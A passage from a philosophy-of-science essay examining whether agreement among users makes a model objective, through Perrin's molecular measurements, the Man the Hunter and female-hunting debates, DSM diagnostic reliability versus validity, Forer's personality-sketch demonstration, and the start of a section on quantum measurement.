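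The measurements depend on the theory they support. To calculate the number of molecules from the heights of grains, Perrin had to suppose that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, which he admitted one could not assert "without hesitation". Van Fraassen considers this normal, since measuring a mass by its acceleration also requires Newton's laws. The measurements still test the theory because their results could have conflicted. In the 1820s Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and found that they did not fit the atomic weights chemists expected. He later said that if he had his way he would "erase the word 'atom' from science". Van Fraassen argues that Dumas was complaining about this failure, not about the idea of invisible things.

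He also points out that Perrin showed how to leave molecules out. If one formula gives N from the behaviour of grains and another gives it from radium, setting them equal eliminates N and leaves a relation between things that people can observe. For example, the figures for radium above imply that the number of Perrin's grains should halve about every 35 micrometres, and he measured roughly 30 micrometres. Someone with no opinion about molecules can use and check this relation.

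But this is an odd relation to find between a radioactive metal and specks of resin in water, and it is natural to ask why it holds. Salmon has an answer. Van Fraassen can say that physics succeeds when it discovers such relations and need not explain them further, but then he leaves unexplained what impressed Perrin and his contemporaries. In his Nobel lecture, Perrin says that the early estimates from gases were not enough to convince people, and that conviction would come "if entirely different paths lead us to the same values". According to Coko, he had been looking for evidence of this kind since at least 1901. Van Fraassen fairly warns that scientists do not choose their words as philosophers do, but Perrin's remark in the lecture is still about molecules.

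Someone who doubts Salmon's conclusion could propose another common cause, as Maunder did for the canals. Maunder specified his, and he and Evans then found that pupils in a classroom drew canals when copying pictures that had no lines. Nobody has found anything besides molecules that would make measurements of grains, hot bodies and radium all give about the same number.

Van Fraassen has a stronger case about what the molecules are like. Perrin usually treated them as hard, perfectly elastic spheres, and other physicists already had good reasons to think this was wrong. If molecules were smooth spheres, warming a gas by one degree would take 1.67 times as much heat at constant pressure as at constant volume. For common gases such as oxygen and nitrogen, the measured ratio is about 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell had called this the greatest difficulty yet for the molecular theory, and Perrin's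 thirteen values of N did not resolve it. The values agreed on how many molecules there are, and a realist can accept that number without believing that molecules are hard, elastic spheres.

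## Man the hunter: agreement among people who share an assumption

The methods that Perrin compared would have gone wrong for different reasons, so they were unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. Researchers lose that protection when they bring the same assumption to every kind of evidence. In the mid-twentieth century, many anthropologists and popular writers believed that hunting by men had driven human evolution. They interpreted fossils, stone tools, the behaviour of other primates and the lives of present-day hunter-gatherers with this idea in mind, and all four seemed to support it.

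Sherwood Washburn and C. S. Lancaster gave the best-known scholarly version in *Man the Hunter* (1968), a volume that followed a 1966 conference in Chicago. Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues explain in *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter* (2026) that Washburn and Lancaster traced tool use, cooperation among men and lasting bonds between couples to hunting. In this account, men killed large animals together and shared the meat with women and children. Raymond Dart had proposed a more violent version, in which humans inherited an instinct for killing from their ape-like ancestors. The playwright Robert Ardrey spread Dart's version in best-selling books. Washburn rejected it, arguing that early human ancestors were more likely prey than predators.

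Much of the evidence for the hunting account came from stone tools, animal bones and reports that men do most of the hunting in foraging societies, which live mainly on wild plants and animals. This evidence was skewed toward hunting from the start because, according to the news article *Women hunt in vast majority of foraging societies, upending old stereotypes*, spearpoints and bones survive longer than fruit, tubers and the tools for gathering them.

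Other anthropologists built a rival account around women's gathering, starting from evidence in the same volume. Richard Lee, one of the conference's organisers, had found that among the !Kung of southern Africa, plants gathered by women made up 60 to 80% of the diet by weight. In the 1970s Sally Slocum called the hunting account "a theory that leaves out half the human species". Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman then argued that women, who needed extra food when pregnant or nursing, had probably invented the first tools, such as digging sticks and containers for carrying plants.

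### Longino on evidence and assumptions

The philosopher Helen Longino examined this dispute in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She argues that an observation becomes evidence for a theory only when someone adds background assumptions, which are beliefs, often unstated, that connect the two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murder suspect whose fingerprints are on the weapon, but who may have used it as a kitchen knife. Suppose there is a 90% chance of finding his prints if he is guilty. If he had almost no other reason to touch the knife, the chance of finding them if he is innocent may be only 1%, so the prints multiply the odds of guilt by 90. If he cooked with the knife every day, the chance is about 90% either way, and the prints are no evidence of guilt. Two detectives who agree that the prints are his can therefore disagree about what they show.

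Longino finds the same pattern in the study of human origins. Supporters of the hunting account took chipped stones to be tools men made for killing and butchering game. But women could have used the same stones to dig up roots, break open seed pods or scrape skins. Fossils also show that canine teeth became smaller. On the hunting account, men with weapons no longer needed large teeth to threaten one another. On the gathering account, women preferred more sociable mates, who had smaller teeth. The stones and teeth are about equally likely on either account, so they give little reason to prefer one.

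Longino thinks the gathering account was valuable mainly because it exposed the hunting account's assumption that men's activities had driven evolution. Researchers who all took this for granted had no reason to defend it, or even to state it. She does not conclude that the gathering account is true, since it also rests on assumptions that researchers cannot test against the fossils.

Archaeologists still face this problem. A woman and a man were buried with stone points about 9,000 years ago at Wilamaya Patjxa, in the Peruvian Andes. *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points* describes wear showing that people used the points from both graves as projectiles and knives. The researchers conclude that both the woman and the man probably hunted large mammals. They concede that men might have placed their own used tools in the woman's grave, but reject this idea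 as needlessly complicated and at odds with how living societies are known to associate tools with gender. Their conclusion still depends on an assumption, but others can challenge it because the researchers have stated it.

Anthropologists also have to choose which primates to compare with humans. Males do most of the hunting in most chimpanzee groups, but bonobos are just as closely related to us. *Woman the hunter, bonobo style* (Hawks 2026) describes new data on 415 successful hunts in two bonobo groups, where females hunted much more often than males. An anthropologist who considers only chimpanzees will find male hunting a more natural starting point for human evolution than one who also considers bonobos.

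### Objectivity as openness to criticism

Longino infers that individual scientists cannot make their work objective by being careful, because people rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares. She treats objectivity as a property of communities, which have it to the degree that they expose their assumptions to effective criticism. She gives four conditions:

1. There are recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, where it earns as much credit as new research.
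2. The community responds, so that its beliefs change over time when critics have a good case.
3. Critics can appeal to public standards, such as accuracy, that the people they criticise also accept.
4. Qualified members have equal intellectual authority, so that no view wins because of its supporters' power.

The 1966 conference met these conditions only in part. It allowed more than ten hours of open debate, but Washburn and Lancaster added their chapter later, so the participants never discussed it. Several participants thought the title *Man the Hunter* was sexist. Washburn had chosen it, and Lee, his student, did not feel able to overrule him. Seventy men and five women attended.

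The participants were less like-minded than this suggests. Besides Lee's figures, the volume contained a report of women hunting among the Ainu of Japan and James Woodburn's findings on the Hadza of Tanzania. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* summarises Woodburn's findings that men rarely succeeded in killing large game and that women fed themselves and their children on plants. Venkataraman and colleagues therefore object to treating Washburn and Lancaster's chapter as the view of the whole conference. But this history supports Longino's conditions more than it does the idea that nobody had noticed the problem. People had evidence against the hunting account in 1968, but the response to that evidence came later, partly from women whom Washburn had trained, including Zihlman. By 1987 even two defenders of a hunting account were calling the gathering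 model "a healthy corrective".

Under the agreement claim, another anthropologist who independently finds the hunting account reliable adds to its objectivity. Longino's account implies that an anthropologist who shares the same assumptions adds almost nothing, but that a single critic who questions them and gets an answer can add a great deal. A community can therefore be objective while still divided on a question, and unanimity does not make it objective if the people who would have disagreed never took part. Popper also relied on scientists criticising one another, but Longino asks in addition who gets to take part and whether anyone listens. Her account is close to the sense of objectivity that Douglas calls interactive.

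### How many foraging societies have women who hunt?

The dispute revived in 2023, when Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues published *The Myth of Man the Hunter*. They found explicit information about hunting for 63 of 391 foraging societies. Women hunted in 50 of the 63, or 79%. For 41 of those 50 societies, the sources indicated whether the hunting was planned, and in 36 of the 41 women set out intending to hunt. Women hunted large game in 17 of the 45 societies with information on the size of the prey. Anderson and colleagues argued that the old division into male hunters and female gatherers had kept researchers from recognising women's hunting.

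An earlier estimate was very different. Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman cite a count from 2009 in which women hunted in only 13 of 179 societies, or 7%. Part of the reason for the gap became clear when fifteen researchers went back to the sources that Anderson and colleagues had used. Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real*, object that the original study put every society into one of two classes, hunting or not hunting. Hadza women counted as hunters although hunting supplied only 1.2% of the food they brought in. Venkataraman and colleagues recorded instead how often women hunted, and considered large game, meaning animals of at least 45 kilograms, separately. The answer depends heavily on what one counts:

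| What counts as women hunting | Societies out of 63 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any documented hunting, as Anderson and colleagues coded it | 50 | 79% |
| Any hunting, even if rare, after recoding | 44 | 70% |
| Hunting "sometimes" or "frequently", after recoding | 35 | 56% |
| Hunting large game "sometimes" or "frequently", after recoding | 9 | 14% |

The recoding lowers the figure by only nine percentage points on the question Anderson and colleagues asked. Most of the difference comes from asking how often women hunt and what they kill.

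The critics also argue that the 63 societies were a biased sample. One weak argument is that 22 of the societies were not in D-PLACE, the database that Anderson and colleagues said they had used, and that women hunted in 18 of these 22 (82%). Women also hunted in 32 of the other 41 (78%), so leaving out the 22 would hardly change the result. A much stronger argument is that the study omitted 18 societies that were in the database and had detailed records of hunting. Nine of the records state that women did not hunt, and the other nine mention only men. Adding all 18 would reduce the share of societies in which women hunted from 79% to 62%, before any recoding.

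Some of the coding was also inconsistent. Anderson and colleagues classified the Jahai of Malaysia as having no female hunters because an ethnographer wrote that Jahai women never hunt, but they classified the !Kung as having female hunters even though ethnographers had said the same about !Kung women. They also counted the !Kung twice, under two names. But the critics' own table lists !Kung women as sometimes hunting smaller animals, so an ethnographer's statement that women never hunt is not always conclusive.

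### What the criticism achieved

In The College Fix's *Scholars question study finding ‘prevalence’ of female hunters in ‘forager societies’*, Cara Wall-Scheffler, the professor on Anderson's team, replied that the two studies differed more than the critics implied, since theirs was about the many kinds of work people do besides hunting. She said her team had found that few societies have rigid taboos against women killing animals, and denied that they had claimed there was no gendered labour. That is a more modest claim than the original paper's, which recommended the word "forager" to acknowledge "the non-sexual division of labor concerning hunting and gathering".

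Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues then published a *Correction* (2024) in the same journal. They added page numbers for their sources and explained their definitions. They had counted any killing of a bird or a land animal with a backbone as hunting, including "acquiring goanna lizards". They kept their conclusions and did not discuss the 18 missing societies.

This exchange satisfied Longino's conditions fairly well. Four of the five original authors were undergraduates, yet specialists took their work seriously enough to check it society by society. In *Debunking a debunking*, an early response, the critics thanked the original authors for sources the critics had not known about. Both sides accepted that the ethnographies should decide the question, and anyone can now look up the pages. Readers can check the list of 18 omitted societies, so they don't have to rely on the count of fifteen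 authors against five, which proves nothing.

Criticism had less effect outside the field. Newspapers had widely reported the 79% figure before the rebuttal came out, and Venkataraman told PsyPost, in *Scientists say media storm around Myth of Man the Hunter study*, that the coverage was "completely unjustified and misleading". In their 2026 history, Venkataraman and colleagues say that many attacks on "Man the Hunter" are really aimed at Dart and Ardrey, whom anthropologists largely dismissed decades ago. They report a rough consensus that women probably specialised in plants and small game, and men in large game and honey, with much flexibility. Researchers still disagree about when this division began. Some put it more than 2.5 million years ago and others within the last 12,000 years.

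Both counts also depend on the same ethnographers, whose assumptions could bias both, much as a common cause misled the observers of Mars. Anderson's team left out societies whose ethnographers wrote only of "the hunters" without giving their sex. An ethnographer who assumed that hunters were men would have had little reason to mention their sex unless women hunted too. If so, the rule removed mainly societies where only men hunted, which inflated the share of societies where women hunted. But ethnographers with the same assumption may also have overlooked women who hunted, which would make that share too low. Recoding the ethnographers' books cannot show which effect was larger.

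Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what people do. *Beyond the here and now* mapped where Hadza men and women went, and found that on average only 13.6% of the land anyone visited had been visited by both sexes. Men mostly travelled alone and went further, while women went in groups to fewer places. This is good evidence of divided labour among the Hadza because it doesn't depend on what an ethnographer thought worth writing down, but it covers only one society.

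### Objections to Longino's account

A community can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Physicists before Einstein had journals, shared standards and plenty of critics, yet nearly all of them believed that the time between two events was the same for everyone. Longino accepts that this can happen. She holds that criticism reduces the influence of individual preferences, but that a community may not notice an assumption until someone arrives who does not share it, so she wants communities to include people with different backgrounds. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she also requires that a belief fit its object well enough before it counts as knowledge, however well it has survived criticism. Surviving criticism is therefore better evidence that a belief is right than agreement alone, but it does not make the belief right.

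Another objection is that people can abuse an equal hearing. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how tobacco companies paid for research and publicity to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. An industry that can pay for a hundred objections can keep a community busy for years, and may even seem to be making it more objective. Appeals to objectivity do not help much, because sceptics can make them too. John, in *Objectivity in Science*, quotes a climate sceptic who complains that science teachers have smuggled politics into subjects that should be objective.

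Longino can reply that her conditions apply to critics too. Critics must appeal to shared standards and respond when someone answers them. A company that repeats an objection after researchers have answered it is no longer taking part in criticism. Her later version also calls for "tempered" equality, which allows people to lose authority by failing to engage. These replies work against the tobacco companies, but somebody has to decide when an objection has been answered. If the established experts decide, they can use the rule to dismiss critics they dislike, including critics like Slocum. Longino could ask for the experts' reasons to be public too, so that outsiders can judge whether they have answered the objection, but this would only make abuse easier to detect, not prevent it.

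Other philosophers think that objectivity requires less. John follows Arthur Fine in connecting it with trust, by which he means little more than a willingness to rely on someone. People usually consult an expert because they can't tell what is true, so being told that a claim is "really, really true" doesn't help them. Learning how the expert reached the claim does help, because they can check the method. John also requires that the method help to represent the world, so an examiner who follows bad marking guidelines to the letter is objective only in a thin, procedural sense.

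Inkeri Koskinen treats objectivity as a matter of averting human errors and prefers to speak of reliance. On this view, a reader can judge a table of 63 societies by knowing which errors are likely and what the researchers did about them, without knowing whether anthropology as a whole gives everyone equal authority. For example, coders may see what they expect to see, so Venkataraman and colleagues used independent coders and measured how well they agreed.

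This is a more practical test for a single study, but it works only for errors people already know about. Two coders who both take "the hunters" to mean men will agree perfectly. Somebody like Slocum had to point out that error, and others had to listen, before anyone could guard against it. Koskinen can fairly answer that no account of objectivity can avert an error nobody has thought of, and that open criticism is itself a way of averting collective bias. In that case, Longino's conditions describe how a community finds the errors that Koskinen's account then tells it to guard against.

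Trust has the same limitation. In 2023 a reader had the usual reasons to trust the 79% figure, which came from a scientific journal and had a reference for every society. The references lacked page numbers, which was a warning sign, but only someone prepared to track down dozens of ethnographies could discover what was wrong.

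## Psychiatric diagnosis: agreement between clinicians and the validity of the categories

Psychiatrists have measured agreement for longer and on a larger scale than the researchers who recoded the foraging societies. Since 1980 many psychiatrists have diagnosed patients from written criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association (APA). This practice closely matches the wording of the agreement claim, because a large group of users applies the same model. Researchers can send one patient to two of these users and compare the diagnoses.

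### Why the manual adopted explicit criteria

Earlier editions of the DSM described each disorder in a short paragraph and left clinicians to decide whether a patient fitted the description. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, pairs of psychiatrists separately examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases. When both were certain, they agreed in 81%.

*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* recounts that a joint US–UK project found American psychiatrists diagnosing schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. According to *The psychiatric interview*, a standard interview and shared criteria could remove most of this difference. The difference therefore came mainly from the psychiatrists, not their patients. *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* describes a 1973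 report that hospitals had diagnosed schizophrenia in healthy people who were admitted after pretending to hear voices. The study alarmed the profession, though others have since disputed it.

Robert Spitzer led the work on the third edition, DSM-III, published in 1980. It listed criteria for each disorder and left out theories about causes, on which psychiatrists disagreed. The current criteria for major depression, for example, require at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* explains that Spitzer's group knew agreement was not enough, but had too little evidence to test whether the categories were right. They hoped that such tests would follow once clinicians agreed.

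Some decisions about the DSM had little to do with evidence. *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Awais Aftab, Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026) quotes Robert Spitzer's reason for requiring five symptoms of depression: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". In *Robert Spitzer's legacy* (2018), Tyrer recalls joking in a lecture that borderline personality disorder got into the manual on the chairman's casting vote. Spitzer growled from the audience, "Don't you believe in democracy?" Psychiatrists can settle on a definition by vote without establishing that the people who fit it have the same illness.

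### Measuring agreement beyond chance

A simple percentage exaggerates agreement, because two clinicians will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose they both see the same 200 patients and have to decide whether each has a certain disorder:

| | Second clinician: yes | Second clinician: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First clinician: yes | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| First clinician: no | 15 | 145 | 160 |

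They agree on 170 patients, or 85%, and each diagnoses 20%. If each had picked that 20% at random, both would say yes to 4% of patients (0.2 × 0.2) and no to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would still agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining 32% they achieve:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

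Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse. When both clinicians make the diagnosis equally often, kappa also measures how much more likely the second is to diagnose a patient if the first did. Here the second clinician diagnoses 62.5% of the patients whom the first diagnosed and 9.4% of the rest, a difference of 53 percentage points.

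Kappa also depends on how common the disorder is, as *Decision-Making Models and Interrater Agreement* points out. If two clinicians each correctly diagnose 90% of patients with the disorder and 90% of those without it, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of patients however common the disorder is. But kappa will be 0.64 where half the patients have the disorder and only 0.25 where one in twenty does. A low kappa may therefore reflect a rare disorder rather than careless clinicians or vague criteria.

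### The DSM-5 field trials

The APA tested draft criteria for the fifth edition, DSM-5, at eleven academic centres, seven for adults and four for children. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes a test–retest design, in which two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions. Agreement is harder to reach this way than when clinicians rate the same recorded interview, because a patient may mention different things on different days. The clinicians, who did not know of any earlier diagnosis, interviewed patients in their usual way and then recorded the symptoms on a computerised checklist. The researchers included patients with several disorders, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

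*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the results. The last two columns below follow from each kappa and the average share of patients who received the diagnosis at the adult sites:

| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa | Lowest and highest site | Second clinician agrees with a "yes" | Second clinician says "yes" after a "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.20 | one site only | 36% | 16% |
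| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 | 50% | 22% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 | 60% | 14% |
| Post-traumatic stress | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 | 82% | 15% |

A patient whom one clinician diagnosed with depression had only an even chance of getting the same diagnosis from another. The criteria for depression had not changed in the new manual, so its wording does not explain the disagreement. The trial report suggests that much of the disagreement came from patients with several disorders. If one clinician diagnoses depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress, and another thinks post-traumatic stress covers all the symptoms, they agree on only one of the four diagnoses. Agreement on post-traumatic stress was also easier to reach because both sites that tested it treated military veterans, and more than 40% of the patients had it.

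Agreement between clinicians could differ greatly between clinics. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. On the constitutive reading, the diagnosis would be fairly objective at the Mayo Clinic and hardly objective in San Antonio, although the clinicians used the same criteria.

People disagreed about whether such figures were good enough. The trial report labels kappas from 0.2 to 0.39 "questionable" and those from 0.4 to 0.59 "good". The trials' designers had said in advance that values between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable, since other doctors often do little better; two doctors examining children's skin infections reach about 0.4. Psychiatrists who had run the DSM-III trials replied that under an older standard, anything below 0.4 is poor, and that the skin researchers had called their own result poor. They added that DSM-III had reached 0.66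 overall.

The designers answered that clinicians in the DSM-III trials had chosen which patients to include, and that nobody had ensured the two clinicians worked independently. Both problems tend to raise kappa, so the fall from 0.66 may not be real. The designers also said they had intended the lower standard for rare disorders. That is reasonable, but it does not apply to depression, which about 30% of the adult patients had.

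### Agreement without validity

Spitzer and Fleiss, in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1974), name reliability and validity as the two main properties of a classification. A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. It is valid if the people who receive it have something in common besides meeting the criteria, such as a cause or a likely outcome. In the field-trial report's example, two nurses with thermometers will almost always agree about who has a fever, but one feverish patient may have flu and another malaria.

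It is easy to write criteria that clinicians apply consistently but that do not identify a real disorder. Suppose a committee defined "hibernal syndrome" as being born in winter, biting one's nails and sleeping less than six hours a night. Clinicians could apply this definition with a kappa close to 1, even if they all thought it was nonsense. Real revisions to diagnostic criteria can have a milder form of the same fault. Replacing "seems emotionally flat" with "did not smile during the interview" would increase agreement, but would also include people who did not smile because they had a toothache. *The psychiatric interview* says that features of mental illness left out of the official criteria have been largely forgotten.

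Diagnostic criteria can also group very different people together. For major depression, 227 combinations of symptoms meet the criteria, and two patients can both qualify with only one symptom in common. One may sleep and eat too little and feel worthless, while the other is slowed down, exhausted and unable to concentrate. Clinicians could agree perfectly on both diagnoses without knowing whether the patients have the same illness.

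Still, reliability matters to validity. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, calls reliability "the first test of validity". If clinicians often disagree about who has depression, any group of patients with the diagnosis will be a mixture, and researchers will struggle to find what its members share. When the errors are random, the correlation between one clinician's diagnosis and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. That limit is 0.53 for depression and 0.82 for post-traumatic stress. The actual correlation could be anywhere below the limit, including zero.

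### Tests that a diagnosis can fail

In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed a way to test whether a psychiatric diagnosis is valid. Researchers should:

1. describe the typical symptoms and circumstances of patients;
2. look for shared results in laboratory tests;
3. exclude people who probably have a different disorder;
4. follow patients for years to see whether their illnesses take a similar course;
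5. check whether the disorder runs in their families.

Later psychiatrists added response to treatment. Robins and Guze applied their method to schizophrenia and found that patients who recovered well differed from the others in the course of their illness and in their family histories. They concluded that schizophrenia with a good outlook was a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. Psychiatrists who agreed that all these patients had schizophrenia had therefore been grouping two illnesses together.

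Ghaemi and Ruffalo argue in *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) that no single test can validate a diagnosis, and that a diagnosis is more valid the more the tests agree. Perrin reasoned the same way when he compared different ways of counting molecules. In psychiatry the methods have agreed less well. *DSM Issues*, by the chair of DSM-5's scientific review committee, quotes a 2002 conclusion that the field had not identified "a single neurobiological phenotypic marker or gene" useful for diagnosis. According to Aftab, the APA's advisers now make an exception only for Alzheimer's disease.

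Aftab summarises some of the evidence on psychiatric diagnoses. People in the top tenth for genetic risk of schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis. If 1% of the population has schizophrenia, only about 2% of this high-risk group does. About 27% of patients with depression have raised levels of a protein that signals inflammation, and these patients respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the most widely used type. Brain recordings and cognitive tests sort people with psychosis into three groups that cut across the existing diagnoses. If these findings hold up, a single diagnosis can cover several conditions, some of which also occur in people with other diagnoses.

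### Critics and dimensional alternatives

Steven Hyman and Thomas Insel, two former directors of the US National Institute of Mental Health, made the best-known criticisms of the DSM. Hyman objects to reification, which is treating provisional categories as if they were known to be real. When journals and funders expect researchers to select patients by DSM diagnosis, researchers studying depression cannot easily discover that its boundary is in the wrong place. In 2021 Hyman argued that mental disorders have a basis in biology but are not natural kinds. In *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM*, Tsou (2016) defines natural kinds as classes that people discover, such as electrons, rather than classes that people invent, such as money.

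Insel wrote in 2013, shortly before DSM-5 came out, that the manual's strength was reliability and its weakness was validity. He compared its approach to classifying illnesses by the type of chest pain, which can come from the heart, the stomach or a strained muscle. He announced that his institute would move its research away from DSM categories. The institute's alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), measures people along dimensions. *The role of RDoC in future classification of mental disorders* (Cuthbert, 2020) explains that researchers define each dimension by both behaviour and biological measurements, such as how someone responds to a threat and what happens in the brain at the time.

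Another alternative, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), starts from statistics on which symptoms tend to occur together. It puts depression and generalised anxiety in the same group, called distress, and separates them from fears such as phobias. This may help to explain the low kappas, because two clinicians who disagree about whether a patient is depressed or anxious may be trying to divide a single problem. Supporters of the network approach suggest instead that symptoms cause one another, so there may be no underlying disease to find. For example, worry keeps someone awake, and lack of sleep makes it hard to concentrate.

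These alternatives have not solved the problem of validity. A 2026 review, *Beyond DSM Categories*, distinguishes describing how symptoms go together, predicting what will happen to patients, and identifying a biological disease. A dimension can describe symptoms and predict outcomes without being a disease. *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* warns of "disparate validation", which arises because the rival systems use different standards. HiTOP can meet its own standard if symptoms go together in the expected way, even if that pattern matches nothing in the brain measurements that Insel's institute wanted.

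### Plans for the next manual

In January 2026 a committee appointed by the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published five papers on the future of the DSM, the association's diagnostic manual. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (American Psychiatric Association, 2026) says a full assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur in many disorders. Clinicians could make a broad diagnosis, such as psychosis, when they did not know enough for a specific one. The committee also wants to replace "Statistical" with "Scientific" in the manual's title.

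WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the DSM will become an online document that the APA can update easily, with no strict timetable. By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) had reported that the APA would adopt the new name. In October, while the APA was still planning the edition, Sears's *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* (2026) reported on an editorial arguing that more categories and biological markers would not fix the manual, and that diagnosis should focus on personal experience, relationships and social context.

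The committee's main paper, *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026), concedes much of what Hyman says. The committee calls it a "valid concern" that the categories are not natural kinds but has found no replacement that is ready to use. The paper also describes what happened after geneticists found the cause of Rett syndrome, which the manual used to include alongside autism. The APA removed it, and some American insurers stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms. A diagnosis that does better on one of Robins and Guze's tests therefore seems more likely to be moved from psychiatry to another branch of medicine.

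Ghaemi and Ruffalo think the committee is avoiding the main question, whether the diagnoses are real. By their count, psychiatrists had 14 validated diagnoses in the 1970s and DSM-III expanded the list to 292, so they call the other 278 "invalid". That doesn't follow, because an untested diagnosis may still be right. But they have good reason to complain that the tests Spitzer's group postponed have rarely led to major changes. Ruffalo would list diagnoses in order of the evidence for them. Aftab similarly wants the manual to report how reliable, stable and predictive each one is, because it now presents well-supported and doubtful diagnoses alike.

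The field trials had some influence on what went into DSM-5. The APA left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, for which kappa was about zero. But it included disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a diagnosis for children with severe, persistent irritability, although kappa was 0.49 at one site and only 0.06 and 0.11 at the other two.

### Useful categories without natural boundaries

The committee defends the categories on practical grounds, because clinicians have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and cannot wait for researchers to find the natural boundaries, if there are any. *Whither DSM?* (2026) adds that a manual can be scientific, in the sense of being based on rigorous analysis of evidence, without implying that every mental illness has a biological cause.

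High blood pressure is a good precedent for choosing a diagnostic threshold by its usefulness. Blood pressure varies continuously, with no natural boundary between high and normal, so doctors choose a threshold above which treatment prevents enough heart attacks and strokes to be worth its costs and side effects. They can move the threshold if trials show that a different one works better. As Aftab points out, most DSM thresholds don't clearly optimise anything. Spitzer's five symptoms might be the best number for deciding whom to treat, but he did not choose it by comparing outcomes for patients with four, five and six symptoms.

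Ghaemi and Ruffalo reply that a diagnosis is useful only if it is true, as a dictionary is useful only if its definitions are correct. The blood-pressure example shows that this is too strict, but anyone who defends a category as useful still has to say what it is useful for. If a quarter of patients with depression respond better to a different kind of drug from the rest, the diagnosis may be good enough for deciding that someone needs help but too broad for choosing a drug. Researchers can test each use separately by seeing how patients fare.

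Clinicians' growing familiarity with a category is weaker evidence. Patients can also learn its criteria and may start to describe their troubles in the manual's words. Ian Hacking calls such effects of a classification on the people classified "looping effects". These effects could raise agreement between clinicians without making the category better at predicting who will recover.

### One sketch for 39 students

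A classroom demonstration shows that it can mean little when people find a description accurate. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later he handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same thirteen statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", most of them from an astrology book sold at newsstands.

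The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4 and five gave it less, for an average of 4.3. On average they marked about ten of the thirteen statements as true. The most critical student accepted five statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the questionnaire 4. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

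These students satisfied a literal version of the agreement claim. Forer had seated them two places apart, so they judged independently, and nearly all of them found the sketch accurate. But they were almost certain to accept it. Thirty-eight of the 39 accepted the statement about self-criticism, so a student's acceptance was almost no evidence that the questionnaire had revealed anything about that student. Forer says that a proper test needs varied predictions that distinguish one client from another. He could, for example, have written real sketches from the questionnaires and asked each student to find their own among five. If the questionnaire were worthless, about four in five students would have picked the wrong sketch.

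Psychiatric diagnoses do better than Forer's sketch because they distinguish between patients, and a label that everybody receives cannot produce a high kappa. If two clinicians gave every patient the same diagnosis, observed and chance agreement would both be 100%, and kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined. But kappa measures only whether clinicians agree with one another. When clinicians say that a category suits their patients, or patients say that it describes them well, they are approving it in the same way that Forer's students approved his sketch.

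The agreement claim is therefore plausible only if "find it reliable" means more than that users agree or are satisfied. The model must make predictions that could turn out wrong, as Popper required of scientific theories, and its users can't be the only judges of whether they do. Someone still has to decide whether a patient has relapsed, but that person need not know the diagnosis or believe in the category. Such a test can give grounds for dividing a diagnosis on which psychiatrists agree, as patients' outcomes and their relatives' illnesses did in Robins and Guze's study of schizophrenia.

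## Quantum measurement: objectivity defined as agreement

A second clinician can check a diagnosis because the first examination usually doesn't change the illness. But measuring a quantum object generally changes it, so a second observer may not find what the first one found. Some physicists have responded by defining objectivity as agreement among observers and working out when the laws of physics allow such agreement.

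An electron has a property called spin, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet. Physicists can measure spin along any direction, but the result is always one of two opposites, such as up or down. Suppose an electron's spin is up. Ruth measures it vertically and gets up. Sam then measures it sideways and gets left or right with equal probability, because spin up is an equal combination, or superposition, of left and right. His measurement leaves the spin pointing in whichever of those directions he got, so when Tess then measures it vertically, she gets down half the time. Ruth and Tess can therefore disagree although neither has made a mistake.

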